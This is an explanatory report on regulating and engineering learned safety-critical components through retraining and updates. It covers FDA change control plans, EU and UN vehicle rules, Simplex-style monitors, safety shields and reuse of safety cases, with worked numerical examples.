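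The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol's tests address those risks. It also covers the combined effect of the changes, because two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, a maker might plan to retrain a heart monitor to ignore brief disturbances in the signal, and also to make it work with a cheaper sensor with a noisier signal. After both changes, the monitor might filter out real warning signs as noise. The impact assessment resembles a change impact analysis, except that the maker writes it before the new model exists.

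### A patient monitor under a plan

The FDA illustrates its guidance with six hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care units that analyses a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model with more data to reduce false alarms. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the sensitivity (the share of real episodes that trigger the alarm) may be no more than a fixed margin below the original device's.

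The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so these figures are invented. The original device has a sensitivity of 90% and raises 10 false alarms per patient per day. The margin is 3 percentage points, so the maker has to show statistically that the new version's sensitivity is not below 87%.

The first retraining reduces false alarms to 7 a day. The measured sensitivity is 89%, and the test is large enough to rule out a true value below 87%. This update falls within the plan, so the maker revises the labelling, informs the hospitals, documents the change in its quality system and releases the new version.

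A second retraining brings the false alarms down to 5 a day, but the sensitivity is only 86%. Some doctors might welcome this version, since staff who hear fewer false alarms may respond better to the real ones, but the maker can't release it under the plan. According to the FDA, the protocol should state that the maker will record such a failure and not implement the change, unless an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If someone had loaded damaged recordings into the test, for instance, the maker could repair them and test again. The maker carries out this investigation itself, so a lenient one could allow unjustified repeat tests, each giving an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. Widening the margin to 4 points would change the plan, and the maker would normally need a new authorisation for that.

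A third retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must file a new submission. Even without the new claim, this version would not qualify under the plan, because its false alarm rate has not improved.

The maker also has to follow the agreed procedure. In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular disorder. The maker retrains the software but has to use a different reference standard, which is the method for establishing the right answer for each patient. The maker therefore needs a new submission, even though the plan allowed the change itself. The FDA applies similar limits in its other examples.

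| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Higher sensitivity and specificity in detecting abnormalities | A claim of better performance in some of the children it already serves |
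| Feeding tube software for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection with equivalent accuracy | Use in a patient group outside the intended population |

The ultrasound example shows how narrow a plan can be. The children were already among the device's intended patients, and the new version worked better for them, but the plan did not include this change.

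A device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized or go to court to stop its sale. A maker does not have to use its plan, and can instead skip a planned change or submit it for an ordinary review.

### What a plan cannot do

A planned change must keep the device within its original intended use. The FDA generally applies the same limit to the indications for use, which describe more narrowly the condition and patients the device is for. It sets these limits because it would find it difficult to judge in advance whether the device would be safe and effective in a new role. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming another device that the software works with. A PCCP therefore helps a maker improve a model for its present purpose but does little to help move it to a new one, which is often when the old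 safety requirements stop fitting.

Revising the plan usually requires authorisation too. The FDA expects that most revisions could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, because the plan determines which versions may reach patients. It intends to focus its review on what is new, and makers can use a simplified submission for some revisions. The IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without a new authorisation.

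The third limit is that improvements made under a plan do not raise the standard for later devices. Most US devices reach the market through a procedure known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has a PCCP, US law requires the maker to compare its device with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan. Suppose the FDA cleared a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, and its maker has since raised that to 94% through two planned updates. A competitor has to compare its new detector with the 90% version, because that is the one the FDA assessed. This rule prevents a new device from relying on evidence that only the predicate's maker has examined.

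The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. When reviewing that submission, the FDA does not intend to reassess whether the changes made under the plan were adequate, but it wants to know how the device now performs. Some updates may therefore never receive a full external review of their own.

Plans save work later, but the IMDRF warns that a submission with a plan takes longer to prepare and is more complex to review, which can delay the launch. It suggests that makers who worry about this could instead submit the plan with their first change to the device. By then they would also know more about the changes the device needs.

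### What experience there is

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first US plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress added them to the law in December 2022. When the FDA wrote its 2024 text, most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning.

The case for these benefits still rests largely on reasoning. The IMDRF gives no figures on time saved or patients' health to support its list, and it describes most of the benefits as possibilities. A count of authorised plans would show how popular they are, but not whether they work. Judging that would require data on how many plans led to an update, how often a new version missed a criterion, and whether devices updated under a plan caused more or fewer problems than devices whose updates a regulator had reviewed.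 Makers record missed criteria in their own files, which outsiders can't see.

The contents of plans are easier to study. The FDA recommends that each device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance a new version must reach, leaving out trade secrets. If makers follow this advice, a researcher can check whether a plan has a numerical criterion or only a promise to maintain performance. If it has only a promise, the pass mark may not have been fixed in advance, and much of the regulators' argument for plans would no longer apply.

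### Japan, the European Union and the UN vehicle rules

Japan introduced a comparable scheme for medical devices, known as IDATEN, in 2020. The authorities confirm a maker's plan for future changes, and the maker then notifies them of each planned change as it happens instead of applying for approval. Under the FDA's guidance, by contrast, a maker mainly documents each update in its own quality system.

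The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of high-risk AI, not just medical devices. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. This should help providers who retrain a system themselves and then release a new version.

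The European rule is much shorter than the FDA's guidance. Article 43(4) does not require an impact assessment for each change, though the documentation must cover how the system will continue to comply. It also does not guarantee external review. For many high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could then write and approve its own plan, and later decide that an update falls within it. A medical device maker whose product needs certification would normally have to convince an independent body.

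These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the start of the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. Cars are largely outside this system because the Act leaves them to vehicle approval rules.

UN Regulation No. 156, which many countries apply, instead requires a car maker to have a certified management system for software updates. Before each update, the maker must determine whether it affects any function covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that type of vehicle. If it does, the maker goes back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. Otherwise, the maker records its reasoning and releases the update. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated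 lane keeping, requires makers to follow the same update rules.

A car maker therefore gets advance approval for its update process rather than for a list of changes. This makes unexpected changes easier to handle, because they all go through the same procedure. However, the maker cannot avoid going back to the authority by meeting a pass mark, because there isn't one. The procedure also relies on the maker to recognise which updates matter. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to the seat heating does not affect the brakes. But a perception network feeds into braking and steering, so it is hard to argue that retraining it has no effect on them. Governments have more recently negotiated a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which relies on a safety case and on monitoring in service. Retraining under this regulation again raises the question of which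 claims in the safety case still hold.

### Changes and effects that nobody foresaw

The main objection to PCCPs is that they cover only changes the maker foresaw, while developers often retrain a model because of something unexpected. The factory vehicle's trouble with white coveralls is an example, since a change plan written with the original safety case would probably not have mentioned clothing.

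A more general entry, such as "retraining for people whom the detector recognises poorly", would have included the coveralls. Regulators prefer specific entries because they can attach a criterion to them. In this case, though, the maker could have specified a test method instead of a list of groups. The plan could have required the detector to get through 3,000 staged encounters with members of any newly discovered group without a miss. It is unclear how far regulators will accept such an entry, since a reviewer would have to be confident that the same test suits groups that nobody has yet identified.

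If a change isn't on the list, the maker has to use the ordinary procedure, as it would without a plan. The objection therefore shows that plans have limited use, but not that they are dangerous.

A planned change with an unplanned effect is more worrying. Suppose that 5% of the unstable patients in the monitor's test data have a pacemaker, and retraining lowers sensitivity for them from 90% to 60% but leaves it at 90% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity falls by 5% of 30 points, or 1.5 points, to 88.5%. In a large enough test, this version would stay within the 3-point margin, and the maker could release it under the plan even though it misses four in ten episodes in patients with a pacemaker instead of one in ten. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups and difficult cases they will test separately, and a separate criterion for pacemakers would reveal the problem, but only if someone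 thought to include it. A regulator who reviewed the actual results might not think of pacemakers either, though a second group of people would at least have looked.

### When a supplier changes the model

The assumption that the maker knows what will change is weakest when the model belongs to someone else. Many new medical products use generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. These products build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from an outside supplier, who may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules, and the agency leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legislation.

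The FDA has recognised the objection about foreseen changes. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency is asking what should happen if a maker can't fully specify future modifications. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from documentation in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before a change. PCCPs are one possible mechanism for changes that the maker can anticipate. The agency also asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's model.

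Some parts of a plan fit this situation better than others. In the description of changes, the maker can write that the supplier will release new versions, but not how they will differ. In the protocol, it can't describe the supplier's training data or methods, or be sure that its own test data are new to the model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA sees this risk with public benchmarks, which may have been part of a foundation model's training data. The impact assessment would be mostly guesswork. Only the performance evaluation works as usual, because the maker can run the same tests on any version. The maker remains responsible for running them because, as Covington points out, the FDA wants an evaluation of the finished device and not just of the foundation model.

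Even a good test helps only if the maker can act on the result. Under a plan, a new version that misses a criterion doesn't reach patients. But if the supplier replaces the model on its own servers, the new version is in use before the maker has tested it. The maker therefore needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, advises makers to negotiate this right along with advance notice of changes. With both, the maker can plan for a supplier's update without knowing what it will contain. The maker could stay on the old version only as long as the supplier kept it available. If the new version failed the test and the supplier was about to stop offering the old one, the maker would have to find another model or withdraw the device.

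Without such a contract, the maker can only try to notice changes quickly. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA that makers repeat a standard performance test every night. If a device answered 1,000 patients a day and the supplier changed the model just after a test, up to 1,000 patients could receive answers from an untested version before the next test. The test would also have to be sensitive enough to detect the change. Nightly testing monitors changes after they happen instead of approving them in advance, so it limits how long a harmful change lasts but does not prevent it.

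The FDA is also considering a voluntary file where suppliers would give it confidential information about their models. Device makers could then refer to this file. According to Innolitics, it could include commitments to announce updates, which a device maker would need to write a useful plan. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for use in any device. The FDA also acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information.

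Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that current US quality rules require a new verification after a design change, but a generative device may change continuously or drift without any separate modification. A PCCP has the same weakness if its tests begin only when the maker changes something. The plan could also include tests at fixed intervals, and the FDA's guidance already mentions regular dates as a possible trigger for an evaluation.

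For such devices, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of the model, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Its clients would also save money before their first sale. But monitoring can find a failure only after the device has been used on patients, so the argument is weaker where a single wrong answer can kill. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed a similar trade when questions about a device's effectiveness remained, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

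## Keeping safety in explicit rules outside the learned component

Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker still has to test every new version before release. Some designers instead try to make safety depend less on the learned component. They add a simpler part that engineers can check thoroughly and that can override the learned component's commands to the brakes, motors or control surfaces. If the simpler part prevents every dangerous action, a badly retrained component can make the system slow or clumsy, but not dangerous. On this view, makers may retrain the learned component as often as they like.

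### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than today's neural networks and began as a way to make updates safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because changing it was too risky. In one anecdote, a line manager blocked an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last attempt to change the code had halted production. Engineers usually protected against failures by running copies of a program on several computers and following the majority result, but this didn't help with upgrades. If they upgraded one computer of three, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, a bug in the new program made the system fail.

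The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues uses two controllers whose outputs need not match. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, trusted one as backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine gets too close to a dangerous state. A new controller first runs on live data without affecting the machine, and takes over only once its outputs have settled. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum (a rod balanced on its end), visitors could rewrite the control software and insert any bug. According to Sha and colleagues, such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

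Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, stop it from adding, deleting or altering any, and check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so engineers can update the fast program without a new proof.

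Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. The monitor only has to check whether a command would leave the machine in a condition that the simple controller can handle. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which normally flies on a sophisticated controller written for it. A second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the 747 laws can manage.

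Engineers have since used neural networks as the complex controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such systems for a pendulum and a small rover, and treated the network as untrustworthy. The network runs in an isolated part of the computer. The sensing, the monitor, the simple controller and the access to the motors are in another part, so a crash or cyber-attack on the network's software can't spread to them. The pendulum's monitor uses a calculated set of states from which the simple controller is certain to restore balance. The rover is too complicated for that calculation, so its monitor uses limits on speed and distance from obstacles. In tests, switching to the simple controller prevented faults caused by the network. Nesti and colleagues add that developers could train a network directly on the physical machine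 under this protection.

In the original design, the simple controller kept control once it had taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network afterwards and retrains it during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks at run time. The backup can then be a neural network too, and only the checks have to be trustworthy.

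The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI programs can fly, shows how much this approach can speed up changes. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the aircraft's safety trip system lets the team update an AI program with flight data and fly it again within hours. Edwards Air Force Base reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, in a programme that ended with mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that in later tests the team added other companies' autonomy software and new safety constraints within three months. These figures come from a test programme with highly trained staff. Judging how much of the safety came from the trip system would require knowing how often it had to intervene.

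For a maker, the main attraction is that the safety case can place the strict requirements on a part that rarely changes. Morikawa and Matsubara, who otherwise demand complete revalidation after any retraining, offer an independent monitor as one way to satisfy existing standards. If the monitor can detect dangerous behaviour and either stop the software or substitute a safe value, developers may treat the learned component as not safety-related and apply only ordinary quality management to it. The monitor has to meet the level of rigour that the hazard analysis had assigned to the learned component, and engineers have to find and remove any cause that could disable both.

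### How a safety shield chooses an action

A Simplex monitor switches to another controller, whereas a safety shield corrects individual actions. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define it in mathematical terms. Engineers write each safety condition as a quantity h(x) that must not fall below zero, where x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. One such quantity is the distance to an obstacle minus the braking distance. A state is safe if none of these quantities is negative. The safe action set is then:

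*U_safe(x) = all actions u for which every state that the machine could reach in the next step is safe.*

The definition says "every state" because a gust of wind or a bump can make the same action turn out differently. If the learned controller proposes an action in this set, the shield passes it on. Otherwise the shield chooses the action in the set that is closest to the proposed one:

*chosen action = the u in U_safe(x) that makes |proposed action − u| as small as possible.*

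Mathematicians call this step a projection. For example, suppose a cart is moving at 1 m/s towards a wall 0.91 m away. It can brake at 2 m/s² and chooses a new acceleration every half second. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the cart would travel 0.625 m in the next half second, reach 1.5 m/s and need another 0.5625 m to stop. The total is about 1.19 m, which is more than the distance to the wall, so the action is unsafe. At 0.4 m/s², the cart would travel 0.55 m, reach 1.2 m/s and need another 0.36 m to stop, for a total of exactly 0.91 m. The shield therefore reduces the acceleration to 0.4 m/s² instead of applying the brakes.

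*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes shields that correct the learning program's chosen action from "preemptive" shields, which act earlier by giving the program a list of safe actions to choose from.

In either case, at least one safe action must always exist. If the cart were already moving at 3 m/s when the shield first checked, no action could keep it safe. Engineers therefore have to define the safe states so that each one has an action that keeps the system safe. For a ground vehicle, that action is usually braking. An aircraft can't stop, so the ground collision system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a predefined manoeuvre. Some products have no such action. A classifier that reads X-rays could only refer a doubtful image to a doctor, and no simple rule can identify which of its confident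 answers are wrong. The approach therefore suits moving machines, or devices such as drug pumps where a rule can limit the dose, better than diagnostic software.

Even with a good shield, retraining the learned component can make the system less safe. Suppose the shield fails once in every 10,000 times it has to intervene. If it has to intervene once a week with the old controller, it will fail about once in 190 years. If it has to intervene 50 times a day with a retrained controller, it will fail about every 200 days. A maker who skips most other tests after an update should at least measure how often the shield intervenes.

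### When the rule no longer fits the vehicle

The factory vehicle's rule of braking at 2 m is based on a speed of 2 m/s and brakes that slow it at 2 m/s². The vehicle now carries heavier parts, which double its loaded weight. The brakes produce the same force, so the vehicle slows at only 1 m/s².

The vehicle still rolls 1 m before it begins to brake, but braking now takes 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m instead of 1 m, so the total stopping distance rises from 2 m to 3 m. Under the old rule, the vehicle has only 1 m left when the brakes engage, and it reaches the person at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1) ≈ 1.4 m/s. This happens even though the detector worked perfectly, nobody retrained it, and the vehicle followed its rule.

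Stolz and colleagues tested this kind of failure in a simulation. Their vehicle has to reach a goal among 10 round obstacles. The shield has one condition for each obstacle:

*h = distance to the obstacle's edge − m v² / (2F) ≥ 0*

Here *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* is its speed towards the obstacle and *F* is its maximum braking force. The fraction is the braking distance. It matches the calculation for the factory vehicle because braking force divided by mass is the vehicle's deceleration. The shield also limits how much of the remaining safety margin the vehicle may use in one step.

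The original vehicle has a mass of 1, a braking force of 2 and an accelerating force of 2, in the simulation's own units. Stolz and colleagues tried 100 combinations of training settings and trained a controller with each of the five best for two million steps, with the shield in place. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5. With a braking force of 0.5 and the original mass, for example, the braking distance is four times as long as before. At each setting, each of the five controllers drove 100 episodes, with new random positions for the obstacles and the goal, under four conditions:

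- **No update.** The shield still uses the old mass and forces.
- **Shield updated.** The shield uses the new values, and the controller stays the same.
- **Controller fine-tuned.** With the updated shield in place, the controller trains for another 200,000 steps.
- **Controller retrained.** With the updated shield in place, a new controller trains from scratch for two million steps.

Without an update to the shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles, mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions at all settings, even though the controller had learned to drive a different vehicle. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. It restricted the controller less when they were strong, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Fine-tuning and retraining improved the driving when the accelerating force was high but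 made little difference at other settings.

This is a small simulation of a simple vehicle with no disturbances to its motion. The shield has the exact position of every obstacle and receives the new mass and forces directly from the simulator. Under these conditions, the mathematics almost guarantees that a correct shield will prevent collisions. The more useful findings are that moderate changes to the vehicle made the old shield fail and that repairing the shield alone restored safety. Stolz and colleagues expect retraining to matter more for complicated machines and for controllers that work closer to their limits.

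Their results also show that frequent interventions alone don't mean the controller needs retraining. When the vehicle was lighter or the accelerating force was higher, the shield intervened more, but the vehicle performed as well as before or better. More frequent interventions do increase the demands on the shield, however.

### Tracing a change to the rules that depend on it

In a real factory, the person who approves a heavier load may not know about the braking rule. A monitor derived from the safety case's assumptions might detect the slower braking, but only once the heavier vehicle is driving. Stolz and colleagues want to find the conflict before then by linking the rule to the design documents.

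A manufacturer usually describes a machine in several models, such as a load table, a brake specification and a simulation. For each model, engineers define a function that calculates which values the shield may use. The load table and the brake specification might together allow a braking rate of no more than 1 m/s². The shield is consistent if its values are acceptable under every model. When someone edits a model, software checks the shield again and calculates new values if necessary. Updates go only from the models to the shield, so editing the shield can't change the recorded strength of the brakes.

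An engineer can correct the rule directly because each number in it has a known meaning. Changing 2 m to 3 m has a predictable effect in every situation where the rule applies. A neural network has no such number for the braking distance, so its developers can only train it under the new conditions and test whether it drives well enough. If fine-tuning fails, they can retrain it from scratch, and if that fails too, they can try a different network. In Stolz and colleagues' framework, developers calculate the shield's repair, but they repair the controller by trying these options until its scores exceed chosen thresholds.

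After editing the number, the maker also has to test the factory vehicle's detector again, even though nobody has retrained it. The detector now has to recognise people at 3 m, and the 3,000 staged encounters only showed that it does so in time at 2 m. The assumption about the floor becomes easier to satisfy, because braking at 1 m/s² requires less grip. Alternatively, the maker could leave the rule alone and limit the loaded vehicle to 1.5 m/s. It would then stop in 0.75 + 1.125 = 1.875 m, which the old detector tests would still cover, but journeys with a load would take a third longer.

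Retraining can also make a rule out of date, for example if the new network is slower and the reaction time increases. In the run-time design of Zheng and colleagues, some of the monitor's thresholds come from tests. Suppose tests showed that a detector is unreliable when its confidence is below 0.8, so the monitor switches to the fallback below that value. A retrained version may be overconfident and give wrong answers at 0.9. The maker therefore has to recalibrate the threshold after every retraining, but not a limit based on mass and braking force.

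Software can build some shields without anyone writing rules by hand. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a mathematical model from a simulated grid world and calculates the shield from it before training starts. If the world changes, the user can run the tool again. Users don't need to read the model, so a mistake in the simulated world could pass into the shield unnoticed.

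### Shields that learn about their surroundings

If a maker doesn't know how heavy each load will be, the safe choice is to assume the heaviest and always brake at 3 m. But the vehicle would then stop needlessly often when empty. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that begin with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in.

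One of their examples is a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The shield lets it accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for one more control cycle. In one version, the train's actual acceleration is *a = θu + φ*, where *u* is the acceleration the controller requests and *θ* and *φ* are unknown constants. Experts use software to prove that the train is safe for any limits on *θ* and *φ*, provided the true values lie within them. The proof represents these limits with symbols instead of particular numbers, so it remains valid when the shield narrows them.

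Measurements contain errors, so a narrower limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield caps the total risk of such errors, for example at 1 in 10 million per episode, and each new estimate uses up some of that allowance. A learning program can choose when to make a new estimate and how to combine measurements, but it has to choose before seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the measurements that happen to allow faster driving.

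Feng and colleagues compared controllers with no shield, with an adaptive shield, and with a version of that shield that could not learn. Higher scores mean better performance, and the scale differs between tasks.

| Task | Score without a shield | Crashes in training without a shield | Score with the adaptive shield | Score with the fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 111 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
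| Train on irregular track, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 103 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot searching for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes. In the train and aircraft tasks, the fixed shield lowered the score considerably, and the adaptive shield recovered from about half to nearly all of the loss. The robot with the fixed shield never learned to find the bridge.

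These are simulations, and the guarantee holds only if the real world fits the family of models the experts chose. Writing the models takes skill, although 27 of the 32 proofs needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could complete each of the others within an hour. A more serious limit for machines that change is that the bounds on fixed quantities such as *θ* can only narrow. Suppose the shield has learned that the empty factory vehicle brakes at 1.6 m/s² or more and so can stop in 2.25 m. If workers then add a heavy load, this estimate is false. The shield would have to return to a stopping distance of 3 m after every loading and start learning again, much as Feng and colleagues restart theirs in each new environment.

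### Rules in ordinary language

Some rules are hard to write as formulas. A household robot shouldn't put a hot drink within a toddler's reach, but engineers would struggle to express "within a toddler's reach" in terms of distances and speeds. Developers therefore write such rules in sentences and use a language model to apply them.

One way to keep safety rules outside the learned component is to have the model read them at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), a classifier for online content, receives a written policy together with the text it has to judge, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the classifier. Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots, using a model to judge a proposed action against a list of written rules called a constitution. The researchers generated rules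 automatically from sources including hospital injury reports, and these rules agreed with human judgements more often than rules written by people did.

The alternative is to train the rules into the learned component. For its Constitutional Classifiers (2025), Anthropic used written rules to generate examples of permitted and forbidden content, then trained classifiers on the examples. Changing a rule requires generating new examples, retraining and testing again. But the classifier doesn't have to process a long policy with each input, and training on many examples can teach it distinctions that a short text doesn't specify.

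Rules that a model reads at run time are quicker to correct, but they lack the braking rule's main advantage, which is that an engineer can calculate the effect of changing 2 m to 3 m. The effect of rewording a sentence depends on how the model interprets it, and retraining or replacing the model can change that interpretation even if the sentence stays the same. These written rules therefore need tests after every change to the text or the model.

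### When the shield relies on learned perception

The main objection to shields is that a rule about distance is useless if the measured distance is wrong. Sha and colleagues assumed that sensors can determine the machine's state, which is reasonable for the angle of a pendulum. But the factory vehicle can only detect people through its camera and the learned detector. If a retrained detector misses someone, the condition for braking is never met, so the vehicle keeps driving even though it is following its rule.

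*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that use learned predictions to choose actions, describes the same path from a faulty input to an accident. In its hypothetical example, a robot loses track of a partly hidden obstacle, predicts that the way is clear and chooses that route, and then has too little time to stop. A shield that used the same faulty information about the scene would approve the route. A shield can correct a learned controller that drives badly, but not a learned detector that it relies on. This is a serious limitation because many of the components that makers retrain, such as pedestrian and traffic-sign detectors, only do perception.

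One reply is to give the shield its own sensors. The factory could fit a laser scanner whose ordinary software stops the vehicle for any solid object in its path. If the scanner alone misses at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters, the vehicle meets its requirement whatever the camera's detector does, and the maker can retrain the detector freely. If the scanner misses 1 in 100, the detector must still notice at least nine in ten of the people the scanner misses. The maker then has to test this after each retraining, particularly with people who are hard for both to detect, such as someone crouching behind a pallet.

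Simple sensors make mistakes too. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention false radar reflections from manhole covers and camera images distorted by lens flare. A second learned detector can be a less reliable independent check than it looks, because components that share data or internal representations can fail together, as Wang and colleagues warn.

Another reply is to allow for uncertainty. Rueß and Burton suggest attaching confidence levels to the position and motion of each detected object. If the factory vehicle's detector can misjudge a person's distance by up to 0.5 m, the rule can demand braking at 2.5 m instead of 2 m. This margin protects a person whom the detector puts in slightly the wrong place, but not one it misses entirely, because then there is no reported distance to apply the margin to. The 0.5 m was also measured on one version of the detector, so the maker has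 to measure it again after retraining.

Both replies reduce performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that a trusted controller may reduce performance to guarantee safety, and Stolz and colleagues warn that wide margins make a shield overly cautious. The factory's scanner can't tell a person from a cardboard box. If the vehicle stopped for harmless objects 40 times an hour and lost 10 seconds each time, it would waste 11% of its working time.

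The factory might want to recover that time by letting the camera's detector cancel a stop when it recognises a box. But if the detector mistook a crouching person for a box, it would cancel the stop, and the scanner would no longer protect that person. The detector would be safety-related again, and the maker would have to test it for this mistake after every retraining.

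## Carrying a safety design into a new use

A maker that has paid for a braking rule, a scanner and thousands of staged encounters will want to sell the result to more than one factory, and may also want to sell it for use in hospitals or on public roads. A new use changes the surroundings, the people and sometimes the law, and the maker often has to retrain the learned component too.

### The case for reuse

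Supporters of reuse point to the cost of evidence. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that verification costs more than $100 per line of safety-critical code, and up to $1,000 per line for highly critical software. At $100 per line, a 20,000-line component would cost $2 million to verify. A company that reuses the code but not the evidence has to pay for that work again. This seems to be common. In a study of the US aerospace industry that the paper also cites, developers reused code most of the time but requirements and architectures much less often.

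A maker can carry over an architecture, a component, an argument or a body of evidence. An architecture, such as a learned detector with a simple monitor beside it, is easier to carry over than test results because it is less specific to one place. Results from 3,000 encounters in one hall are evidence about the people and lighting in that hall. The easiest parts to carry over are therefore often not the ones that cost the most to produce.

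The basic obstacle to reuse is that safety is a property of the whole system. Šljivo and colleagues point out that engineers can analyse hazards only for a specific system in its context. A brake that stops a vehicle in 2 m may be adequate in one building and dangerous in another.

### Safety argument patterns

Engineers have long reused arguments by copying text from an old safety case into a new one. *Safety Case Patterns*, a late-1990s paper by Kelly and McDermid, explains why this is risky. A critical assumption in the argument may be false in the new context. Nobody records where the text has been copied, so if someone later finds a flaw in the argument, it is hard to tell which other projects contain it.

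Kelly and McDermid propose using safety argument patterns. The idea comes from software design, where programmers document solutions that have worked before, and originated with the architect Christopher Alexander. A pattern consists of a written description and a Goal Structuring Notation tree with gaps in it. In one simple pattern, the claim "{System X} is safe" rests on the claim "{Function Y} is safe", which engineers repeat for every safety-related function. They must also show either that the functions don't interact or that their interactions cause no hazard. Symbols in the tree mark the names to fill in, the claims that still need support and the choices to make. The description explains the pattern's purpose and where engineers should and should not apply it. Without this description, Kelly and McDermid expect "ignorant and inappropriate use".

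Their fully worked example concerns the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The pattern divides hazards into three classes. Engineers must eliminate an intolerable hazard or reduce its risk. For a tolerable hazard, they must argue that it comes with some benefit, that they have taken measures against it, and that the cost of reducing the risk further would be disproportionate. For the remaining hazards, they must show that the risk is negligible.

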